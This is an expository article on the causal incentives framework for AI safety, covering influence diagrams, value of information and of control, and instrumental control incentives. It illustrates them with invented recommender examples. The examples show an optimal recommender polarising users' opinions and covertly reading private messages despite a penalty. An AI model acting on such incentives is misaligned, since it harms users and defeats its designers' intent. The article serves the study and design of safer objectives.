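# Agent incentives from causal decision structure: what an AI system gains from observing and controlling, and how this can oppose its principal's wishes

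## Background: drawing a decision problem as a causal graph

The causal incentives framework is a method for working out what an AI system in a given setting would gain from knowing certain facts and influencing certain things. An analyst draws the setting as a graph whose arrows stand for cause and effect, marks what the system chooses and what it has to maximise, and reads the answers from the arrows. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford developed most of the method between 2019 and 2021, building on influence diagrams from decision analysis and the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

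One of the standard examples in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is a content recommender, an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, so they reward the algorithm for clicks. They do not want it to make clicks easier to get by showing polarising posts that change the user's opinions. The designers are the *principal*, the person or organisation whose wishes the system is meant to serve.

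Nobody in this example wishes the user harm, but if people with hardened opinions click more, a reward for clicks also rewards hardening opinions. This is true whether or not anyone noticed it when writing the objective. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a recommender is meant to benefit its users, but "benefit" is left undefined and success is measured by time on the platform. Content that leaves a user angry, misinformed or addicted can score well on that measure because it holds attention. Looking for bad intentions does not help with such systems, but one can examine what the set-up rewards.

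An agent's incentives depend on its surroundings as well as its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude, but that the safe altitude differs between aeroplanes and helicopters. They note that their analysis predicts behaviour, imperfectly, without knowledge of the agent's inner workings, by assuming that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. Whether trained systems meet that assumption is an empirical question, but the definitions below describe an agent that does.

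### Decisions, utilities and everything else

A *causal influence diagram* (CID) is a graph of nodes and arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. It has three kinds of node. A decision node represents something the agent chooses, such as which posts to show. A utility node represents a quantity the agent maximises, such as clicks; if there are several, the agent maximises their sum. All other nodes are chance nodes, such as the user's opinion. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. If someone intervenes from outside to change X, this can affect only the nodes that can be reached from X by following the arrows.

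Arrows that point into a decision are called *information links*, and they show what the agent observes before it chooses. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its objective. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the system cannot measure this and sees only a proxy, the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an arrow from physical activity to step count, an information link from step count to the recommendation, and arrows from both activity and recommendation to fitness. It has no information link from physical activity to the recommendation, because the system does not observe activity directly.

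Omitting an arrow from a CID is generally a stronger assumption than including one. Omitting an arrow from X to Y assumes that X has no direct effect on Y, whereas including it only allows for a direct effect, which may be weak or nil in a particular model. Much of what one can prove from a CID depends on which arrows its author left out, so carelessly omitting an arrow can be a worse mistake than including an unnecessary one.

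The recommender diagram that Everitt and colleagues drew in 2021 has five nodes: the posts, the clicks, the user's opinions after seeing the posts, the user's original opinions, and a model of those original opinions that the algorithm uses to choose posts. The running example below uses only the first three, which are enough for most purposes.

### The running example

A recommender chooses between calm posts and provocative posts. The user's opinion is then either neutral or polarised, and the user either clicks or does not. The graph has an arrow from posts to opinion, one from opinion to clicks, and one directly from posts to clicks, since people respond to the content as well as through whatever it has done to their views. Calm posts leave the user's opinion neutral; provocative posts polarise it. The probability of a click depends on both:

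| | Opinion neutral | Opinion polarised |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Provocative posts | 0.35 | 0.70 |

These figures are invented for illustration and describe no real platform.

Two of the table's four cells never occur when the system runs normally, because calm posts always come with a neutral opinion and provocative posts with a polarised one. We still need those cells to answer questions about influence, such as how often a user would click on provocative posts if those posts did not change their opinion.

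A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The tutorial slides *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) illustrate this with a causal network in which rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and rain and the sprinkler together affect whether the grass is green. Each variable has probabilities given its causes. The network becomes an influence diagram when the sprinkler's probabilities are removed and an agent that can see whether it is raining controls the sprinkler. The agent's policy then takes the place of those probabilities. With two kinds of weather and two sprinkler settings, there are four deterministic policies (always on, always off, on when dry, on when wet), and any random mixture of them is also a policy.

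In its three-node form, the recommender observes nothing before it chooses, so its only policies are "show calm posts", "show provocative posts" and mixtures of these. Each policy has an *expected utility*, which is its average utility over all chance outcomes. If a click has utility 1 and no click has utility 0, the expected utility is the probability of a click. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected utility. More than one policy can be optimal, so several of the incentive notions are defined by what all optimal policies have in common. If some optimal policy lacks a behaviour, the objective does not require that behaviour.

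A graph with a single decision can represent many problems. Everitt and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that one decision is enough for supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction, and for bandit problems, where an agent picks one option and receives one reward. The decision can also be the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that acts step by step.

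### Interventions and potential responses

Causal models are needed because observing something and bringing it about have different consequences. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis (2024), shows the difference with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy in 90% of cases when the sprinkler is on and in 10% when it is off. A passer-by who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. A gardener who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5. Turning the sprinkler on produces healthy grass 90% of the time. The table of how often the sprinkler and healthy grass occur together is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which way the causal arrow runs.

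Pearl's way of writing this down begins with *structural functions*. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and one background variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The background variables are independent of one another, and all the chance in the model comes from them, so once their values are known, everything else can be calculated. In the recommender, the function for opinion involves no chance and returns "neutral" for calm posts and "polarised" for provocative ones. For clicks, let the background variable be a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, representing the user's resistance to clicking that day. The user clicks if the number is at most 100 times the relevant entry in the table. With calm posts and a neutral opinion, the user clicks for the numbers 1 to 40, which gives the required probability of 0.40.

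An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the graph, this removes all the arrows into X and leaves all the arrows from X in place, which is why the gardener's transplanted grass does not affect the sprinkler.

The *potential response* X_d is the value that the variable X would take if the decision were d. In the running example, with O for opinion, O_calm is neutral and O_provocative is polarised. The potential response of clicks, U, also depends on the user. Someone whose number is 60 does not click under calm posts (U_calm = 0), because 60 is above the threshold of 40, but does click under provocative posts (U_provocative = 1), which polarise the user's opinion and raise the threshold to 70. Someone whose number is 38 clicks either way. If no route along the arrows leads from the decision to X, then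 X_d equals X for every d. This is true of the user's original opinions in the five-node diagram, which the choice of posts cannot change.

Potential responses can also be nested, which lets us follow an effect along only one route. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Going online affects test results both directly and through attendance. Suppose the lecture stays offline. The nested response is what the test results would be if attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online and everything else stayed the same. This isolates the part of the effect that passes through attendance. The same construction can separate the clicks that posts get by being interesting from those they get by changing the reader.

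A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim") is a CID together with the functions and probabilities that fix how each non-decision variable depends on its parents. It is a decision problem because the decision has no function. Once a policy supplies one, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which every intervention and potential response is well defined. For example, the recommender's graph, table and resistance number make up a SCIM. Adding the policy "show provocative posts" turns it into an ordinary causal model of a user on a platform.

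Functions take more effort to specify than probabilities, and they can add assumptions that randomized experiments cannot test. Carey stresses that two models can agree about the outcome of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened to a particular individual. In the recommender model above, one number governs a user's reaction to both sorts of post, so everyone who clicks on calm posts would also have clicked on provocative ones. Suppose instead that each user has two independent numbers, one for calm posts and one for provocative posts. The click rates stay the same, both in the table and in any experiment that assigns posts to users at random, but some of the people who click on calm posts would now have ignored provocative ones.

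Statisticians have criticised causal notions that rest on such comparisons. The comparisons combine settings that can never hold together, so establishing them takes assumptions that no experimental data could test. Carey accepts this criticism and says that his thesis cannot always avoid such notions. The nested potential response is one of them. It poses no problem here, because the analyst writes down the model and so knows its functions. The problem arises when someone wants to estimate such a quantity on a live system from data about its users.

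### When one variable carries information about another

An agent benefits from an observation only if it provides new information about something that affects the agent's utility. Often the graph alone can show that it doesn't. The test, called *d-separation*, checks whether every path between two variables is blocked, given what is already known. A path may run along the arrows or against them. Three patterns of arrows cover every case.

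In a *chain*, one variable influences a second, which influences a third. For example, physical activity raises the step count, and the tracker uses the step count to estimate the distance walked. The estimate on its own is evidence about activity. Knowing the middle variable blocks the chain, so someone who already has the step count learns nothing more about activity from the estimate, because the tracker computed it from that count and nothing else that bears on activity.

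In a *fork*, one cause has two effects. Physical activity affects both the step count and fitness, so a high step count is a sign of fitness even though the tracker does not make anyone fit. If we already know how active a person is, the step count provides no further information about fitness through this path. Knowing the middle variable of a fork therefore also blocks the path.

A *collider*, by contrast, is blocked while its middle is unknown and opens when we learn the middle or one of its consequences. Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate causal graphs with Pearl's burglar alarm, which either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off, and which may lead the security company to call. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, so while nobody knows about the alarm, learning of one doesn't change the probability of the other. But if we know the alarm has rung, hearing on the radio that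 there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. The same is true if we know only that the security company called.

A path is blocked if it contains at least one blocked pattern. A set of known variables Z d-separates X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if it blocks every path between them. In the recommender, knowing the user's opinion blocks the chain from posts through opinion to clicks, but the direct arrow from posts to clicks remains. The opinion therefore does not d-separate posts from clicks, and the posts still carry information about the clicks.

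If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every model with this graph. If Z does not d-separate them, then they are dependent given Z in at least one such model. They may still be independent given Z in a particular model, for instance because two effects cancel.

### What a graph admits and what a model has

The same asymmetry applies throughout the framework, which therefore distinguishes having an incentive from admitting one. A SCIM, with its functions and probabilities specified, either *has* a given incentive or lacks it. A graph *admits* the incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it.

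Suppose we replace the recommender's table with one whose two columns are equal, so that opinion makes no difference to clicks. The graph stays the same, because an arrow permits dependence but doesn't require it. The recommender then gains nothing by influencing the user's opinion. The graph is still compatible with an incentive to influence opinion, because other tables would create one. We can't tell from the graph alone whether the original table does, so we have to calculate it.

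If the graph does not admit an incentive, no choice of numbers will create it, so a designer can rule it out without measuring anything, as long as the graph is right. If the graph does admit the incentive, whether it is present depends on the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that their graphical tests are *sound*, meaning that when a test rules an incentive out, no model with that graph has it, and *complete*, meaning that when a test does not rule it out, some model with that graph does. Completeness implies that no sound test using only the graph can rule out more incentives than theirs.

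The paper acknowledges two limits of these tests. They ignore quantities, so they cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and they require the analyst to know the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues reply that much of this structure follows directly from design choices, because the people who build a system decide what it observes and what counts as its reward. That is fair for the information links and the utility node. It is much less convincing for the arrow from posts to opinion, because that arrow is a claim about people and designers cannot choose it.

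### From aids to decision to predictions of behaviour

Influence diagrams began as a tool to help people make difficult decisions. Analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard, Matheson and colleagues, 2006). The usual decision tree gives each possible sequence of events its own branch, and there were too many scenarios to fit in one. The diagrams were intended as smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates, but they also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005, first published in 1984), opens with the point that mathematical descriptions are a poor way to communicate with most people, who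 have no training in them.

For some years the diagram was only a convenient way to describe a decision problem. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (2013) recounts that solving one originally meant unfolding it into a decision tree and working backwards from the outcomes. In 1986 Ross Shachter of Stanford showed how to solve the diagram directly, by removing nodes and reversing arrows until only the value of the best policy was left. *DAVID* (Shachter 2013), a 1980s description of his Macintosh program that went online much later, includes an example that anticipates much of incentive analysis. An oil company must decide whether to drill. Adding an arrow from "amount of oil" to "drill" and solving the diagram again shows what it would be worth to know the amount of oil beforehand.

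The arrows in these diagrams were only partly causal. An ordinary influence diagram specifies the effects of the decision, but not the effects of intervening on other variables. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) connected influence diagrams to Pearl's work through a class of diagrams in canonical form. Canonical form supports what-if reasoning only about variables downstream of the decision, so it cannot show how the decision itself would respond to a change in the world. In 2002, Philip Dawid proposed something close to the SCIM, which he called a functional influence diagram. *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (Shachter, 2016) separated two questions that later work took up: whether a decision affects a variable, and whether observing a variable before deciding affects the decision.

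All of this served the person making the decision. In their 2021 paper, Everitt, Carey and their colleagues "invert the perspective" and use the diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do when its training optimises an objective. The mathematics is nearly the same, but someone other than the decision-maker now uses the result, and for a different purpose. An oil company that learns the value of knowing how much oil there is may pay for a survey, while a platform that learns what its recommender could gain by influencing users' opinions has a reason to rewrite the recommender's objective.

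In his thesis, Carey recalls discussing with Tom Everitt in 2019, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, whether Pearl's models could help with AI safety. The framework's first paper, published in February of that year, was about which nodes an agent has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control. Within a year, Carey and colleagues found a fault in its definitions, which counted things the agent could never bring about. For example, a chess program always had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if it had no means of doing so. To fix this, they introduced the SCIM, which can represent what an agent can affect by its own decision. The 2021 paper combined the two lines of work and distinguished four notions: value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

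## What an agent would gain from knowing

The recommender in the running example observes nothing before it chooses. Real platforms keep records about their users to choose better. To see how much such a record would help, suppose the recommender chooses only a post's topic, not its tone. Half its users like sport and half like music. A user clicks on a post with probability 0.6 if it matches their interest and 0.2 if it does not. As before, the figures do not describe a real platform.

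A recommender with no information about the user picks the right topic half the time, whatever it does, so its expected clicks are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If it has a profile that is correct for 80% of sport fans and 80% of music fans, its best policy is to follow the profile, which raises expected clicks to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

| What the recommender observes | Best policy | Expected clicks per post |
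|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either topic | 0.40 |
| The profile | Follow the profile | 0.52 |
| The true interest | Match the interest | 0.60 |

The profile is therefore worth 0.12 clicks per post. The true interest is worth 0.20 to a recommender that has nothing else, but only 0.08 to one that already has the profile. Once the recommender sees the true interest, the profile adds nothing. The value of a piece of data to a system thus depends on what else the system observes.

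### Materiality and value of information

V*(M) denotes the expected utility of an optimal policy in the model M. An observation X is *material*, to use Shachter's term, if removing its information link lowers V*(M). In the example, the profile is material because removing its link lowers expected clicks from 0.52 to 0.40.

*Value of information* extends this to variables that the agent does not observe. The analyst adds an information link from X to the decision and checks whether X is material in the enlarged model. The value is V* with the link minus V* without it. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) writes it as a difference between two maxima, because the agent adopts the best policy available in each case. In an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give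 the example of Mr Jones deciding whether to water his lawn. The weather forecast has value for him, but the arrival of his newspaper does not. They add that the comparison makes sense only if Mr Jones adapts his watering to what he can see.

A single agent can always ignore what it sees, so the value of observing X is never negative. Adding a link from X to the decision is also easy, because the decision has no function to rewrite. The only restriction is that X must not be downstream of the decision, since the new link would then create a loop. For example, we can ask what the recommender would gain from knowing a user's original opinion, but not from knowing the opinion its own posts will produce.

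The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined value of information in 1966. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also calls it the value of clairvoyance, and notes that the difference in value between two diagrams only approximates it. The exact figure is the most the decision-maker would pay for the information, and paying can change how much risk a person is willing to take. For an agent that maximises expected clicks minus costs, the two figures are equal.

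### Reading it from the graph

The graph alone can often show that an observation is worthless. X is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. In symbols, with D for the decision, Pa(D) for what the agent observes and U(D) for the downstream utilities, the condition is

X ⊥ U(D) | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}.

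Otherwise X is *requisite*. For a variable the agent does not yet observe, one adds the link and then applies the same test.

The condition counts only downstream utilities because information about a utility the agent cannot affect does not help it choose. If the recommender's score included a bonus for last month's new subscribers, data that predicted the bonus would not improve its choice of posts. The set includes the other observations because X must add something to them. It also includes the decision D, because every observation has an arrow into D and D affects utility. Without D in the set, even a coin toss the agent could see would pass the test, since the toss could influence clicks through the agent's choice.

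Everitt and colleagues describe how to do the test by hand in their 2019 paper. You first mark the decision and all observations other than X, then follow the arrows forwards from the decision to a utility node. From there, you travel backwards along the arrows without passing through a marked node, and you may turn forwards at any unmarked node. If you reach a marked node while going forwards, you turn back. X is requisite if some such walk reaches it.

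In the recommender's graph, the user's interest has one arrow to the profile and another to clicks. The test for the profile marks only the choice of posts. The walk goes forward from posts to clicks, back to the user's interest and forward to the profile, so the profile is requisite. If an advertising firm computes a label from the profile alone, and the recommender sees both, the test for the label marks the posts and the profile. The walk reaches the profile again, but because the profile is now marked, the walk turns back and never reaches the label. No choice of numbers could make the label useful to this recommender.

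A variable can also fail to be requisite because it is unrelated to the outcome. Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades and observes each applicant's gender and high school. They assume that high school affects the quality of an applicant's education, which affects the grade, and that gender affects neither. High school is therefore requisite and gender is not.

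There is always an optimal policy that uses only the requisite observations. An analyst can therefore delete every information link from a nonrequisite observation without lowering the utility the agent can attain. The remaining graph is the *minimal reduction*, and several later tests start from it.

Variables that are immaterial when tested one at a time cannot always be removed together. Suppose the recommender sees both the profile and an exact copy of it. Removing either one leaves expected clicks at 0.52, so neither is material, but removing both lowers them to 0.40. The graphical test avoids this mistake because it discards the copy, which comes from the profile, and keeps the profile. Someone who audits a system by switching off its data sources one by one could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

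### Why the graph cannot show more

An agent's other observations can make a variable useful as well as redundant. Suppose the recommender has no profile of the user, but knows whether the user and a certain friend have the same interest. The friend is equally likely to prefer sport or music, independently of the user. Either fact alone, the friend's interest or whether the two match, tells the recommender nothing about the user's interest, so expected clicks stay at 0.40. With both facts, the recommender can work out the user's interest and reach 0.60. The friend's interest is therefore worth 0.20, but only to a recommender that also knows whether the two match. In the graph, "same interest" is a collider between the friend's interest and the user's, and observing it opens the path between them.

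This is a small case of the construction that shows the criterion is complete. If the test fails to rule out X, there is an open path from X to a downstream utility, and Everitt and colleagues choose functions along that path that make X valuable. They place hidden values, equally likely to be +1 or −1, at the points where the path branches outwards. Each collider shows only whether the hidden values on either side of it are equal. The utility is +1 if the decision matches the last hidden value and −1 otherwise. An agent that observes X can work out the first hidden value, use the first collider to work out the second, and continue to the last, so it earns 1 every time. Without X, it knows how the hidden values are related but not any of the values themselves, and every policy earns 0 on average.

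If the path has no colliders, a coin toss is enough to show that observing X can be valuable. In an example from Van Merwijk and colleagues, X is a fair coin toss and the agent gets a utility of 1 for matching it. Its expected utility is 1 if it sees the result and 0.5 if it does not.

For a model built this way, a stricter test based on the graph alone would therefore wrongly indicate that the agent gains nothing from knowing X. The soundness half of the result dates from around 2000, when researchers mostly wanted to delete links to solve diagrams faster and had less reason to ask whether the remaining links could matter.

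### Dependence is not enough

Completeness needs a special construction. Variables that are not d-separated are dependent in some model, but utility can depend on X without the agent gaining anything from knowing X.

Suppose users click more at weekends, so that a matching post gets 0.7 clicks on average instead of 0.6, and a mismatched one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A recommender that follows the profile then averages 0.62 clicks at weekends and 0.52 on weekdays. The day of the week predicts clicks well, but following the profile is the best policy every day, so the value of knowing the day is zero. An agent that maximises expected utility also gains nothing from knowing a variable that changes how widely utility varies but leaves its average unchanged for every action.

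An earlier attempt at a completeness proof missed this difference. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013), first published in 1999, tried to identify which past observations a decision needs, so that a computer solving the diagram could leave the others out of its tables. It counted a variable as required if the variable was d-connected to a relevant utility, given everything known before the decision.

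Everitt and colleagues found two faults in this rule. First, the set of things known before the decision includes the variable being tested, and once a variable is given, no path from it remains open. Taken literally, the rule would therefore reject useful observations, including the high school in the university example. Leaving the variable out of the set fixes this. Second, the set omits the decision, which must be included for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

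The second fault is more serious because rewording the rule does not remove it. Nielsen and Jensen argued that a variable is required whenever the probabilities of the outcomes that determine utility vary with it. This shows only that the outcomes depend on the variable, which is also true of the day of the week. A proof must also show that the variable can change which action has the highest expected utility. The construction with hidden values does this for single decisions. Two other groups independently reached the same result in 2020.

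Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the graph can overstate an agent's incentives. They cited a theorem by Christopher Meek, by which d-connected variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and suggested that it could probably be adapted to incentives, which would make overstatement rare. The weekend example makes this seem too hopeful for value of information. If each of the four click rates changes by a percentage point or two, matching the user's interest is still best on every day, so knowing the day is still worth nothing. A variable that passes the graphical test can therefore have zero value across a whole range of models, without the exact coincidence that the cancellations in Meek's theorem need.

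### Acting to get information

So far the recommender has received the profile for free. Suppose it can now choose whether to buy the profile for the equivalent of 0.05 clicks. If it buys, it sees the profile before choosing a post and expects 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.47. If it does not buy, it expects 0.40. Buying therefore brings a net gain of 0.07, and is better at any price below 0.12.

Information can be valuable to an agent without giving it an incentive to gather that information. The profile would have a value of 0.12 even if nobody sold profiles, because the definition assumes a link from the profile to the decision. This value affects behaviour only if the agent can change what it observes and would lose less by doing so than the information is worth. The benefit comes entirely through a later decision, so a recommender that was going to show everyone sport anyway would lose 0.05 by buying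 the profile. Gathering information is in this sense an *instrumental* aim, which the agent pursues because it helps with something else.

Decision analysts have long studied such cases. In the oil wildcatter's problem, which *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) uses as an example, a prospector decides which of two seismic tests to run, if any, and then whether to drill. A test doesn't change how much oil there is, so it is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision about drilling. The single-decision criterion doesn't cover this problem because it involves two decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the criterion to many problems of this kind, and *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) studies the rest.

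When a variable has value but no information link, Everitt and colleagues expect that the agent may infer it from what it does observe, as a recommender infers interests from a profile. If the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may instead find a way to observe the variable directly. Their examples are a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards and a company that orders an extra market analysis. The poker player is the more worrying case for a designer, because a diagram based on the game's rules would not include a link from the opponent's cards to the player's decision.

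### Data collection that no designer asked for

The same arithmetic can favour surveillance. What follows is a calculation from the model and does not describe the conduct of any real platform.

Suppose that the recommender can also read a user's private messages, which reveal the user's true interest. Reading them raises expected clicks from 0.52, with the profile alone, to 0.60. The designers asked for clicks and never mentioned messages. Since the objective does not count the user's loss of privacy, every optimal policy reads the messages, however much the user minds.

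The designers might respond with a penalty of 0.10 for reading messages. A recommender with the profile then expects 0.50 if it reads them and 0.52 if it does not, so it leaves them unread. Later the designers delete all the profiles, also to protect privacy. The recommender now expects 0.40 if it does not read the messages and still 0.50 if it does, so it reads them despite the penalty. Deleting the profiles has made the messages more valuable to it.

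The penalty is also too small if the knowledge lasts. If the recommender shows a hundred posts to a user whose interest does not change, and learns nothing more from the clicks, reading the user's messages once yields roughly eight extra clicks. A single penalty of 0.10 barely reduces that gain. The incentive also extends beyond the platform's own users. If the recommender knows whether a user and a friend share an interest, it can gain from learning about the friend, who may never have signed up.

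A principal would want an agent to gather some kinds of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues use their criterion to confirm that a machine rewarded for serving a person's goals can gain from observing what that person does or asks for. A recommender could ask its users whether they prefer sport or music, and an honest answer would be worth 0.08, the same as reading their messages. But if the question annoys some users and loses 0.03 in clicks, while secretly reading their messages loses nothing, the optimal policy is to read the messages secretly.

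## What an agent would gain from controlling

A recommender that knows what a user likes can serve that user better. If it could change what the user likes, it might do better still. In the example of sport and music, suppose sport fans click on sport posts with probability 0.7, music fans click on music posts with probability 0.5, and everyone clicks on a mismatched post with probability 0.2. A recommender with no information shows everyone sport and expects 0.45 clicks per post. If it can see each user's interest, it expects 0.60, a gain of 0.15 over having no information. If it could turn every user into a sport fan, it would expect 0.70, a gain of 0.25.

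The *value of control* of a variable X is how much attainable expected utility rises if the agent may also choose how X is set:

max over π and g of E_π[U_g] − max over π of E_π[U].

Here π is the agent's policy, g is a new structural function for X, and U_g is the utility when g replaces the old function. The agent picks π and g together, so it can adapt its policy to its control over X. The value of control is never negative, because the agent can keep the old function.

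The new function must have the same inputs as the old one, namely X's parents in the graph and X's own background variable. It is more flexible than do(X = x), which sets X to a constant, but it cannot use variables that had no arrow into X before. In the recommender example with a profile that is right for 80% of users, the click rates are again 0.6 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. The user's interest is a parent of the profile, so the agent may replace the profile's function with one that copies the interest without error. Expected clicks then rise from 0.52 to 0.60, so the profile's value of control is 0.08.

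Improving the profile helps only because the recommender reads it before choosing a post. It doesn't make users more likely to click on a given post. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called this control for information, as opposed to direct control. In their example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake, making the user more active would improve fitness directly, while updating the step counter's firmware would help only because a more accurate count leads to a better recommendation.

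### Testing for value of control

An agent can gain from controlling a variable X only if there is a directed path from X to a utility node, as Shachter already knew in 1986. The path must be directed because influence travels only forwards along an arrow. Information can also travel backwards, as when wet ground is evidence of rain.

That test is too permissive because some paths run through the agent's own decision. In the earlier advertising example, a firm computes a label from the profile alone, and the recommender sees both. The graph has a path from the label through the choice of posts to clicks. But the label adds no information to the profile, and no new function for the label could change that, because it could use only the profile and random noise. An optimal recommender can therefore ignore the label however anyone changes it.

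The minimal reduction is the graph without information links from nonrequisite observations, so it lacks such paths. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. In the recommender's graph, the reduction removes the link from the label but keeps the link from the profile, so only the profile meets this condition.

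The proof that the test is sound uses the fact that there is always an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. Suppose the minimal reduction has no path from X to utility, and the agent replaces X's function with any other. The changed model still has an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. Under that policy, X cannot affect utility, so the agent would do just as well with the original function and gains nothing from controlling X.

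To prove the criterion complete, one has to find, for any graph containing the path, a model in which the agent gains from controlling X. If the path avoids the decision, let X be 0 and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. An agent that can set X to 1 then raises its utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof reuses the chain of hidden values used to show when information can be valuable, but X now controls whether the agent observes the signal. While X is 0, the observation is always 0 and the agent's average utility is at most 0. Setting X to 1 restores the signal, and the agent always gets a utility of 1.

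Value of control and value of information often go together, but Everitt and colleagues gave two cases in 2019 in which they do not. Exercise makes gym clothes dirty, so seeing dirty clothes would tell the calorie system about activity that the step count may have missed, but dirtying the clothes some other way would not make the user fitter. Conversely, if the system already knows the tracker's firmware, it learns nothing useful from facts about its designer. It could still gain from a more skilled designer, because the tracker would then be better.

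### Valuable but out of reach

A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. In the five-node recommender diagram, every node except the decision can have positive value of control, including the opinions the user held before seeing any posts. The user's original interest in sport or music is a numerical example. A recommender with the profile would gain 0.08 clicks per post if it could make everyone a sport fan and show everyone sport, but no arrow in that model leads from posts to interests, so no policy can achieve this gain.

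Mr Jones, who waters his lawn, would likewise gain from controlling the weather, as Everitt and colleagues note in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. The 2019 paper gives the example of gravity, which many people might want to weaken. If value of control were the only measure of an agent's drives, controlling the weather and weakening gravity would both count as drives.

An analyst may still want the longer list when the diagram is uncertain. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that a player can make *Super Mario* run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. A diagram drawn from the rules of the game would show no route from those moves to the game's internal workings. Value of control identifies variables an agent would exploit if it found a route the analyst had missed, but it does not measure how likely the agent is to find one.

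### Influence the agent already has

Value of control can also miss influence that the agent already uses. In the running example of calm and provocative posts, the recommender's best policy is to show provocative posts, which polarise the user's opinion and bring 0.70 clicks. If the recommender could also set the user's opinion directly, it could reach any of the four cells in the table: 0.40 for calm posts with a neutral opinion, 0.45 for calm posts with a polarised opinion, 0.35 for provocative posts with a neutral opinion, and 0.70 for provocative posts with a polarised opinion. The best of these is still 0.70, so the value of control over opinion is zero, because the recommender already produces the opinion it would choose.

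Half of this recommender's clicks depend on its having changed its users' opinions, but an auditor who looked only at value of control would conclude that it had no stake in those opinions. To detect this dependence, we have to leave the agent's powers as they are and ask whether its influence through a variable affects its utility.

The nested potential response U_{X_d} makes the question precise. It is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision still affected everything else. Everitt and colleagues explain it in their post by imagining two copies of the agent's decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy while leaving the second at the agent's actual choice changes expected utility, the agent's influence through X matters.

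The formal definition adds the conditions under which this comparison takes place. A model has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some possible observation pa and some alternative decision d such that

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Carey and colleagues stated these conditions in full in 2020, but the 2021 paper leaves the choice of d implicit. The recommender in the running example observes nothing, so pa drops out. Its only optimal policy is to show provocative posts, and the only alternative is to show calm ones. The copy that acts directly stays at "provocative", while the copy that acts through opinion changes to "calm", which leaves the opinion neutral. This lowers expected clicks from 0.70 to 0.35, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

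We can trace the same change through individual users' resistance numbers. Users with a polarised opinion click on provocative posts if their number is 70 or lower, while users with a neutral opinion click only if it is 35 or lower. Users numbered 36 to 70 therefore click on provocative posts only because those posts have changed their opinion. Of these 35 users, the five numbered 36 to 40 would also have clicked if the recommender had shown them calm posts, but the other 30 would not.

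The condition has to hold for every optimal policy. Suppose calm posts also brought 0.70 clicks, whatever the user's opinion. Showing calm posts would then be optimal too, and a recommender that showed them would get the same clicks whether the user's opinion was neutral or polarised. Because this optimal policy would not rely on influencing opinion, the model would have no control incentive on opinion.

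Statisticians know this quantity from mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl's *natural indirect effect* is the expected change that comes through the intermediate variable alone. In the running example, switching from provocative to calm posts has a natural indirect effect through opinion of 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. An instrumental control incentive on X means that, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect through X.

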